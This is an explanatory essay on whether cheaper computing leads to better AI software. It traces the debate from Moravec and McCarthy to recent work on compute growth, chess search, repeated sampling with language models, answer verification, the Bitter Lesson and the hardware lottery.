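# How cheap computing could speed up progress in AI software

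## The claim that cheap hardware produces better AI software

Computing has been getting cheaper for more than a century, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of its heaviest users. Cheaper computing lets an existing AI program run faster. AI researchers have argued since at least the 1970s about whether it also leads people to develop better programs.

AI researchers call processing power *compute*. They measure it as either a total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) or the number of operations per second (FLOP/s). AI software consists of the algorithms, training methods and settings that use those operations to do something useful, such as win a chess game or translate a page.

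In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument that many forecasters had relied on, that cheap hardware produces better AI software. They listed the ways in which abundant computing might have this effect.

### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg found versions of the argument in the writings of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. It runs:

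1. Computer hardware will go on improving exponentially, and within several decades it will deliver inexpensive processing power beyond that of the human brain.
2. If human-level processing power were inexpensive, people would probably develop the software for broadly human-level AI within two decades.
3. So there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog post about the talk, gives different numbers, with cheap human-level processors by about 2040 and human-level AI within 30 years of that. The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Anyone can extrapolate a price curve to support the first, but there is no such curve for the arrival of software, and the two accounts differ by a decade on how long after the hardware it would come.

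Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, gave the fullest explanation of why cheaper hardware should lead to better software. He compared the computers of the day with animal nervous systems and estimated that the computers fell short by a factor of about a million. He claimed that AI already had brute-force solutions to most of its problems, meaning methods that get their results mainly from many simple operations, and that only weak machines made them impractical. Researchers therefore looked for methods that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that such methods existed. He compared this to designing the perfect aeroplane from first principles. With enough engine power even a shingle will fly, he argued, and engineers refine aerodynamics best once they have some experience with bad aeroplanes. Similarly, more computing power would make crude AI programs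 work, and experiments with those programs would then show researchers how to improve them.

Two decades later, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started from the retina, which processes about ten one-million-point images per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, so matching the retina would take about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines to reach that level in the 2020s.

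Moravec also gave evidence that better software follows cheaper hardware. When widely available computers reached 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s, good programs for reading printed text appeared, which relied on hand-built feature detectors. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. The extra power had changed the kind of program people wrote, not just its speed. This is probably his best evidence for the second premise, though it comes from a few fields.

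In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) based his forecast of greater-than-human intelligence "largely" on the hardware trend, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) treated developing the software as a separate step, and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

Solomonoff (1985) fits the argument worst of the three. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he assumed that the cost of hardware would halve about every four years, but he called a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and thought it could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. He expected human-level machines perhaps a decade or so after the theory. In his forecast, cheap hardware matters most at the end, when it lets people build ten thousand copies of the first such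 machine.

### The objection that hardware does not program itself

John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, answered the 1976 essay within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false" and suspected that the computers of 1976 would suffice if someone programmed them well enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy's joke that the field was short of two Newtons and three Einsteins. Still, McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

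According to Sandberg, Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers (2010) later attacked the second premise on the same grounds, arguing that people could have extremely powerful hardware and still not know how to run an AI on it.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) pointed out that Moravec's examples came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They had chosen areas where they thought the limit was how much knowledge a program had, and there is no particular reason for progress in those areas to track processor speed. Moravec replied that these researchers had misjudged their problem, since most human skill is unconscious and needs enormous computing power as well as enormous knowledge. He allowed that other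 bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vast computing power, but he held that computing power was setting the pace of progress at the time.

Vinge also came to take the software problem seriously. In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he thought the Singularity could plausibly fail to happen if people never worked out how to "do the software". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he suggested that such a failure might follow from a law under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same fixed amount to software effectiveness, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. Vinge offered this as a scenario, without measurements to support it.

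These objections show that the second premise does not follow from the first, though they do not refute it. Anyone who believes it still needs to explain how cheap computing leads to better software.

### Cheap computing and abundant computing

A program's abilities depend on how much computing its owners buy, and for thirty years falling prices did little for AI. By Moravec's count, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS because AI laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of more powerful ones. In the 1960s they used machines that cost a few million dollars. By the early 1980s many groups bought Vax computers for about $100,000, and later they bought workstations for about $10,000. In 1990 a personal computer with the same 1 MIPS cost $1,000. Laboratories chose cheaper machines because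 money was tight, more groups had to share it, and some researchers still thought that the early machines should have been powerful enough.

Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, laboratories don't fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. If progress depends instead on the largest computer that any researcher can use, he argued, the typical 1 MIPS workstation proves little, because some laboratories had bigger machines. Moravec answered the second point from experience, which showed that a laboratory's large computer can be of little use for the programs people want to run. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a 4,096-processor Connection Machine, but communication delays kept him to about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop computer.

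Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one human, and he expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. AI companies did not wait for hardware to become that cheap before using much more of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

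Prices have moved far more slowly. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that the FLOP/s a dollar buys doubled about every two years for the graphics processors common in machine learning. That is growth of about 1.4-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI (October 2026), in "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months", estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. (Cunningham and colleagues, a month earlier, still used an older Epoch estimate of 3.3-fold a year for AI chips.)

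If the older price trend still holds, the two figures give a rough division of the growth:

growth in computing sold = growth in computing per dollar × growth in spending

2.5 ≈ 1.4 × 1.8

If total computing grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per dollar grows 1.4-fold, spending on chips would be rising by about 80% a year and would account for more than 60% of the growth in computing on a logarithmic scale. The price trend is the less certain figure because it is based on chips released up to 2021. Even if computing per dollar doubled every year, the fastest pace Moravec reported for the late 1990s, spending would still have to grow by 25% a year. Over ten years, computing per dollar would increase about 29-fold at the 1.4-fold rate, while total computing would increase about 9,500-fold.

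AI developers have had abundant hardware since 2010 mostly because they and their investors paid for it, so "cheap hardware" is a poor description of what they had. Falling prices alone would have given AI much less computing than it got, and a halt in spending could slow the supply even while chips keep improving.

### From faster programs to better programs

More computing can improve what a program does without any change to the program. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, got its performance largely from specialised chips that examined 200 million positions a second. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, better software allows the modern chess program Stockfish to match Deep Blue's playing strength on an ordinary personal computer from 1994.

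The usual measure of such a gain is the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which an improved method cuts the compute needed for the same result. The chess post puts the gain from modern algorithms at a factor of about 100.

Shulman and Sandberg's list contains both kinds of effect. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon passed it on in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a survey of arguments about the arrival of human-level AI. Three of the routes are direct, in that the computing itself acts on AI programs or on the search for them:

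- Existing brute-force methods run faster and so perform better.
- Where no such method exists yet, abundant hardware gives researchers a reason to invent one.
- Researchers can afford many more experiments on algorithms. They can try out settings, or use evolutionary search, in which a computer varies candidate programs, tests them, keeps the best and repeats.

The other two are indirect, because cheap computing first brings about something else:

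- People produce and process enormous datasets, which improve AI systems.
- The computing industry grows, and with it the number of researchers.

The first route requires no new ideas, so McCarthy and Chalmers's objection does not apply to it, but by itself it improves performance, not software. The other four are proposed explanations of where new software comes from, and the second premise of the hardware argument depends on them.

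In 2010, Sandberg found the link between hardware and AI performance "pretty weak, but not non-existent" in many domains, and thought that software improvements often allowed bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that the field was waiting for rare insights, and that ten thousand people working for one year could not replace a thousand working for ten. However, he wrote before nearly all of the growth in AI spending, when researchers had cheap computing but seldom used large amounts of it.

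### How computing enters AI progress

Hanson and Moravec ended their exchange with a simple model. Moravec supposed there were 1,000 researchers, each of whom costs $100,000 a year and has a computer that costs the same amount. If computing per dollar doubles every year, their computers reach human-level power in year 20. Firing half of the researchers and spending the money on computers for the rest moves the date to year 19. Keeping only ten researchers, each with a supercomputer, moves it to year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then.

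Hanson replied that the model lacked a "production function", a formula for the rate of successful trials given the number of researchers and the power of their machines. Without one, nobody can tell which of Moravec's plans is best.

Cunningham and colleagues offer such a framework for present-day AI. It starts from *algorithmic efficiency* (A), the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, A doubles. *Algorithmic progress* is growth in A, or the arrival of methods that make new capabilities possible. One simple measure they use is the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

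Compute has three uses in this framework. *Training compute* (T) goes into the run that produces a finished model. *Experimental compute* (E) goes into runs that test ideas without producing a finished model. *Inference compute* (K) runs trained models, including AI agents that do research. The public mostly sees the results of T, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. They found no data on how much AI companies spend on K for research.

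*Research labour* (L), the work of human researchers and engineers, completes the list. In a simplified form the scheme has two lines:

capability = g(A × T)

growth of A = f(L, E, K, A)

In the first line, doubling A raises capability as much as doubling T. This is an approximation, because some improvements are *scale-dependent*, meaning their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute used. A method may help a small model only a little but a large one a great deal.

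In the second line A appears on both sides, because past discoveries affect the next ones. They can make further progress easier, by providing tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. A standard formula from the economics of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues start from, shows the effect with labour as the only other input:

growth of A per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

λ measures how much extra labour speeds up discovery. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find, so with L fixed, A still rises but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth rate. Keeping that rate steady therefore requires a growing research effort, and cheap computing could help if E and K can supply part of the increase.

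The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to experimental compute were 0.5 at every scale, quadrupling that compute would double the pace of progress. Elasticities can also vary with scale. Under Vinge's logarithmic law, the elasticity of software with respect to hardware would shrink towards zero as the hardware grew.

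The effect of cheap hardware also depends on how the inputs combine. Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for a lack of the other, and *complements* if it cannot. If E and L are close substitutes, a laboratory can buy computers instead of hiring researchers. If they are strong complements, new computers soon sit idle because too few people have ideas to test on them. Moravec's ten researchers with supercomputers would be held back by their small number only in the second case. Estimates of these quantities disagree.

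The items on the 2010 list apply at different points in the scheme. The table separates evolutionary search from other experiments because evolutionary search automates part of the researcher's work.

| Route | What computing adds to | Effect in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Existing brute-force methods run faster | T, or the compute used when the program runs (K) | Capability rises and A stays where it was |
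| Researchers invent methods that need much computing | T, which changes what researchers work on | L goes into methods that pay off at large scale, and A rises there |
| More experiments on algorithms and settings | E | A grows faster |
| Evolutionary and automated search | E, and K where AI models propose the candidates | A grows faster with less L for each discovery |
| Larger datasets | T to learn from the data, K where models generate or filter it | Capability rises, and better data can count as a gain in A |
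| More researchers | L through a larger industry, K through AI agents | A grows faster |

Data fits least well. Cunningham and colleagues treat it as a separate input to capability, because a developer can have plenty of compute and still lack good data. The last row also means something different now than it did in 2010. Shulman and Sandberg's indirect route relied on people taking up computer science as the industry grew, which takes years. A company that runs AI agents on research tasks can convert compute into research work directly. The amount of work it gets from that compute depends on how capable its models are, so capability feeds back into the growth of A.

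## Existing brute-force methods running faster

Cheap computing improves AI most simply by letting an unchanged program perform more operations. Moravec's 1976 essay gives an example from computer vision. He estimated that the human visual system takes in ten one-million-point images a second and applies about 1,000 simple operators to each. Each operator passes over the image once, for instance to pick out edges. A PDP-10, a typical computer in the AI laboratories of the time, needed 160 seconds to apply one operator to one such image, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match this.

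McCarthy used these numbers to argue against Moravec in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. Running a thousand operators at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, for one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine would cut the job to about nine hours. McCarthy reasoned that if there were a brute-force solution to vision, someone should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture. This is a useful test of any claim that a method lacks only speed, because such a method should already work, but slowly.

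Chess programs passed that test. They played whole games in the 1950s, badly, and faster machines made them better.

### Searching further ahead in chess

As Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, explain, a chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and evaluates the positions it reaches. More computing lets it look further ahead or evaluate each position more carefully. Looking further ahead soon becomes expensive. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so an exhaustive search to a depth of d half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) has to evaluate this many positions:

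positions = 35^d

Six half-moves lead to 1.8 billion positions. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, that takes about nine seconds. Seven half-moves take more than five minutes and eight take more than three hours. A thousandfold speed-up therefore adds very little depth:

log 1000 / log 35 ≈ 1.9 half-moves

Chess programs do better with *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips moves that cannot affect the final choice. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then checks an alternative and finds that one of the opponent's replies wins the program's queen. It can reject the alternative without examining the other replies, because that move is already worse than the first.

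Pruning saves the most work when the program happens to examine the best moves first. In that ideal case, a search of d half-moves evaluates only about 2 × 35^(d/2) positions and still picks a move as good as the one an exhaustive search would find. A thousandfold speed-up then adds about 3.9 half-moves of depth. At Deep Blue's speed, a search of twelve half-moves would take 18 seconds with ideal pruning and more than 500 years without it. Real programs order their moves imperfectly, so pruning saves them less.

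Pruning is a software improvement that at best roughly doubles the depth a given machine can reach. Even with pruning, multiplying computing power by a given factor adds only a fixed number of half-moves.

### Returns in five fields

How much a deeper search is worth in practice has to come from data. Thompson and his co-authors collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field they fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

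performance = a + b × log10(compute)

Here b is the gain from ten times as much compute. The last column of the table inverts each slope to give the compute needed for one further step.

| Field | Data | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation explained by compute | Compute for a further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 observations, programs from 1957 to 2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 2.6 times for 100 points |
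| Go | 104 observations since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 2.5 times for 100 points |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 observations | Error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | About 1,000 times for 1°F |
| Protein folding | 5 contest entries | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 31 times for 10 points |
| BP's offshore exploratory wells | 33 observations | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85%, after removing the time trend | 1.7 times for 10 points |

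Elo is the rating scale used in chess. A player with a 200-point lead can expect to win about three quarters of the points in a match. The protein score measures how closely a protein's predicted shape matches its real one.

Weather forecasting is the clearest example of how much more computing a brute-force method can need to improve. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how the cells affect each other, and doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. The computing power of the US weather agency grew nearly a trillionfold from 1956 to 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Based on a line fitted to the data, reducing the error by another degree would require a further thousandfold increase in computing power.

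Moravec wrote in 1998 that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as researchers' hardware. In these five fields, performance rose by a roughly constant amount each time computing multiplied by ten, which looks much slower. Part of the difference comes from the scale used. A 400-point Elo lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. The return to computing in chess is therefore fairly large when measured in odds, but forecast error in degrees has no similar conversion that makes its gains look larger.

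The lines also compare different programs from different years, so they mix the effect of faster machines with that of better software. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use more computing. They argue that computing itself causes improvement, because engineers test this directly (the weather agency can let a forecast run longer and see whether it improves) and because the owners of these systems have paid heavily for more of it. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it does not show how much of each slope is due to computing alone. Chess offers a clearer estimate of the effect of speed, since the Deep Blue team expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase when it planned its hardware. Tests that run old chess programs on new machines also separate the two effects.

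The protein and oil results are weaker evidence. Only five entries from about 200 protein-folding papers had usable figures on computing, and two of those were versions of AlphaFold, which used new methods as well as more computing. In oil, the researchers dropped three of the four companies they had planned to study because they lacked good data. The share of BP's wells that succeeded rose by 43 percentage points, but it cannot keep rising like that for long because it cannot exceed 100%.

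### What better chess software saved

A fit of this kind can hide large gains from software. Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov in 1997, and in 2003 the program Deep Junior drew a six-game match with him. According to Muehlhauser and Salamon's survey, Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions per second and Deep Junior about 15 billion, a hundredth as many. The comparison is rough because Deep Blue's specialised chips did not run ordinary instructions. Even so, the gain from better software was far larger than the roughly sevenfold increase in compute that those six years would have brought at 38% a year, the average growth rate in the chess data.

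Computing explains 88% of the variation in chess strength, but individual programs can still be well above or below the fitted line. The line gives a rating of about 3,090 for Deep Blue's speed and about 2,600 for Deep Junior, which had a hundredth of that speed. Judged against Kasparov's rating of about 2,800 at the time, Deep Blue played worse than the line predicts and Deep Junior played better. Deviations of this size hardly affect a fit that covers six decades and a hundred-millionfold increase in computing, but over six years they can matter more than the hardware.

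### Trying many times with a language model

Language models offer a newer way to spend computing on an unchanged program. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated. Two runs on the same problem can therefore give different answers. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is:

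1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 tries give a 95% chance. The extra tries use more inference compute (K) but require no further training.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran models up to 10,000 times on each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in published software, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try and 56% with 250. The best single-try system at the time fixed 43%. Many tries with a cheap model can also cost less than one try with an expensive model. Five tries with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for about $11, while one try with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

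The chance of failing to solve a given problem shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but the success rate across a set of problems rises much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower rise to the hardest problems. Suppose each try has a 10% chance of success on half the problems in a set and a 0.01% chance on the other half. A hundred tries per problem would solve practically all of the first half and 1% of the second, or about 50% overall. Another 9,900 tries per problem would raise the total only to about 82%.

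Real sets contain problems of every difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that if the number of very hard problems follows a certain pattern near p = 0, then for large k:

−log(average success rate) ≈ a × k^(−b)

When the success rate is already high, the left-hand side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. Halving that share takes twice as many tries if b is 1, and about ten times as many if b is 0.3. A test of the explanation on 128 mathematics problems, using a family of small models, showed both the fast exponential improvement on each problem and the slow improvement of the average.

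Better software can save computing here as well. In *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a small model was allowed 1,319 tries in total on a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. When it retried each problem until it solved it, it solved 33.6% of them. With a schedule called "reset and discard", which avoids using many tries on hard problems, it solved 81.3%. The first method would have needed about two and a half times as many tries to match that. With three times the original number of tries, the two methods solved almost the same share, 98.3% and 99.0%.

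### Finding the right answer among the wrong ones

All these success rates assume that someone can recognise a correct answer when it appears. A proof checker such as Lean can do this for formal mathematics, because it accepts only valid proofs, but many other fields have no such tool. Brown's team tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another open model, on mathematics problems that had no automatic checker. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% at 100 tries to 98.4% at 10,000. The team then tried to pick out the right answers by taking the most common one or by having another model score them. The share of problems for which the best method picked a right answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting fails on hard problems, where a correct answer may turn up only once in a thousand tries and lose to a more common wrong one.

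Imperfect checkers are a subtler problem. Suppose a try produces a correct answer with probability c, and a wrong answer that passes the check with probability f. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is:

c / (c + f)

This formula does not include the number of tries, so more computing does not change the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With c = 0.01 and f = 0.005, that share is a third.

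Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this with programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They accepted any program that passed a problem's standard tests, then ran the accepted programs through a much more thorough set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. For some of these models, even the accepted programs were correct less often than a stronger model's first try, so no number of tries would let the weaker model catch up. When Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each faulty program accepted, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing was free.

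More tries also don't help with a problem that a model always gets wrong. Brown's team found that one family of models solved none of a set of competition programming problems, even with 10,000 tries per problem. Using several different models doesn't fully solve this, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors.

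*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a case where running more models gave a worse result. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5% and took far less computing than running all 15.

### Larger budgets for recent models

Recent models can also put computing into one long attempt, in which they use tools, test their work and revise it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the broadest measurement of how much this helps. It tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with much larger token budgets than usual. The table covers its five main benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The last two columns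 compare one long run with ten shorter runs that together have the same token budget.

| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
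| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains from a larger budget vary widely between benchmarks. A budget more than 600 times as large barely raised scores on HealthBench, while one about 80 times as large raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 12 points. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. In a separate set of cybersecurity exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

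These scores count a problem as solved if any of a model's answers was right, so they too depend on someone being able to identify the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, but only 9 when it wasn't told. On three of the five benchmarks, more than nine in ten unsuccessful runs ended before using their full budget because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

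Newer models gained less from independent runs. On FrontierMath, three of the more recent ones did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. But newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets than older models did, mostly because they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. Training and inference compute are therefore partly complements, since a better-trained model can make more use of a large inference budget. The formula fitted to the chess results doesn't include this effect. McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods throughout, and they regard their results as a lower bound on what more inference compute can achieve.

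### Old methods that become usable

In all these cases the extra computing raises performance while algorithmic efficiency (A) stays the same. The case is less clear when faster hardware lets people use a method they already knew about but could not yet use. The most important example is neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by adjustable connections. In *backpropagation*, the usual training method, a program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts all the connections slightly. It repeats this over a great many examples.

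David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation widely known in 1986. By 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had used it to read handwritten postcodes. But larger networks took too long to train, and many researchers in computer vision preferred other methods for the next two decades.

Graphics processors were designed for video games, but they sped up backpropagation because they perform many multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what it requires. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues used graphics cards to train large, plain networks with ordinary backpropagation, adding distorted copies of the training images. The networks reached an error rate of 0.35% on a standard set of handwritten digits, the best result until then.

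Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on 1.2 million photographs, which took two graphics processors five to six days. In that year's ImageNet contest, the main competition in image recognition, it had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Besides faster hardware, some newer techniques contributed to this result, as did a set of labelled photographs larger than any available in 1986.

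Backpropagation only partly passes McCarthy's test. Small networks did work on slow machines, but nobody could have demonstrated the 2012 network on one, because training it took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken a 1 MIPS computer about 16,000 years. A researcher in 1990 could only guess from small networks how a large one would perform. McCarthy's test works for methods that need a lot of computing to process each picture, but researchers who rely on it could wrongly reject methods that need a lot of computing to learn.

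Whether this counts as software progress depends on the measure. Backpropagation needed about as many operations to reach a given result in 2010 as in 1990, so graphics processors by themselves did not raise A. But people did change the software they used, replacing hand-built feature detectors with networks that learned their own features. This is the best support that running existing methods faster gives the hardware argument, because cheap computing turned a known idea into better programs. It can happen only where someone has already had the idea. Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about how common such ideas are, which is hard to settle in advance because a method that needs more computing than anyone has will look like a poor one.

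## Incentives to invent methods that need more computing

Backpropagation was a known method that became useful once machines were fast enough. In the second route that Shulman and Sandberg list, cheap computing has its effect earlier, by changing which methods people try to invent.

### How prices direct invention

Economists have long studied the same effect with labour and machines. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that a change in relative prices encourages inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Daron Acemoglu's *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014) traces the idea of induced innovation to this remark. In AI, the two main factors are compute and people's time. As compute gets cheaper, people's time becomes relatively expensive, and this encourages researchers to develop methods in which a machine learns what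 a programmer would otherwise have to write by hand.

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2001) describes two effects that influence what people invent. The *price effect* draws inventors towards scarce factors of production, because these are expensive and using less of them saves more money. The *market size effect* draws them towards abundant factors, because an invention that makes a factor more productive is worth more when people have a lot of it. For example, if a method gets 10% more out of every chip, a company with a million chips gains a thousand times as much as a company with a thousand. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily one factor can replace the other. When they are close substitutes, scarcity raises a factor's price only a little, so the market size effect is stronger.

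A small example shows how this affects the choice of method. Suppose that researchers could build either a rule-based program or a learning program for some task, and that x is the base-10 logarithm of the compute they use:

rule-based score = 50 + 5x

learning score = 20 + 10x

| Compute (units) | x | Rule-based program | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 65 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 80 | 80 |
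| 1,000,000,000 | 9 | 95 | 110 |

A laboratory limited to 1,000 units of compute has no use for the learning program, and few people there would spend years inventing it. Above a million units, the learning program is a better choice than the rule-based one. The rule-based program would need a thousand times as much compute to match what the learning program does with a billion units.

The incentive also depends on how soon the learning program will become useful. Going from 1,000 units of computing to a million takes ten doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every two years and the budget stays the same, that takes 20 years, which is longer than most researchers would wait. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and at that rate it takes four to five years. Fast growth in spending therefore gives researchers more reason to invent such methods well before the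 computing is available.

A careful researcher could also notice the learning program's promise early, because it gains ten points between 100 and 1,000 units of computing while the rule-based program gains five. But this works only if somebody has already built the lower-scoring learning program, and if both trends continue.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers have repeatedly backed rule-based programs for too long. He wrote that most of them worked as if the available compute would never change, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program. But far more compute becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. In his account, built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes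 from general methods that can use more compute. He named two such methods, search and learning.

Sutton's examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision. In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entries that used detailed knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game. Large-scale search and learning overtook those methods about 20 years after the same had happened in chess.

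These cases fit the crossing lines in the example, but they also suggest that researchers respond slowly to the incentive. Sutton thought that they kept returning to human knowledge because it gave quick results and was personally satisfying. Because he chose cases in which general methods won, his essay does not show how often researchers tried a general method and got nothing. He also noted that vision networks still rely on some human design, since they use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image.

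### The hardware lottery

The example assumes that all compute has the same price, but hardware makes some operations much cheaper than others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is neural networks. An ordinary processor handles complex instructions well, but data reaches it one piece at a time through a single channel. This makes it slow at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

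Suppose a new chip cuts the cost of matrix multiplication by a factor of 100. For a program that consists of matrix multiplications, this raises x by two on the same budget, which gives the learning program above 20 more points. A program that relies on other operations gains nothing. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication.

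Specialisation can also reinforce itself. Developing a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers design for methods that already have paying users. Those methods then become even cheaper, and more researchers choose them. Hooker concedes that the evidence is limited, because it is hard to know how a rejected idea would have performed on different hardware. The capsule networks show that an unusual design is expensive to try, but they may not have been better.

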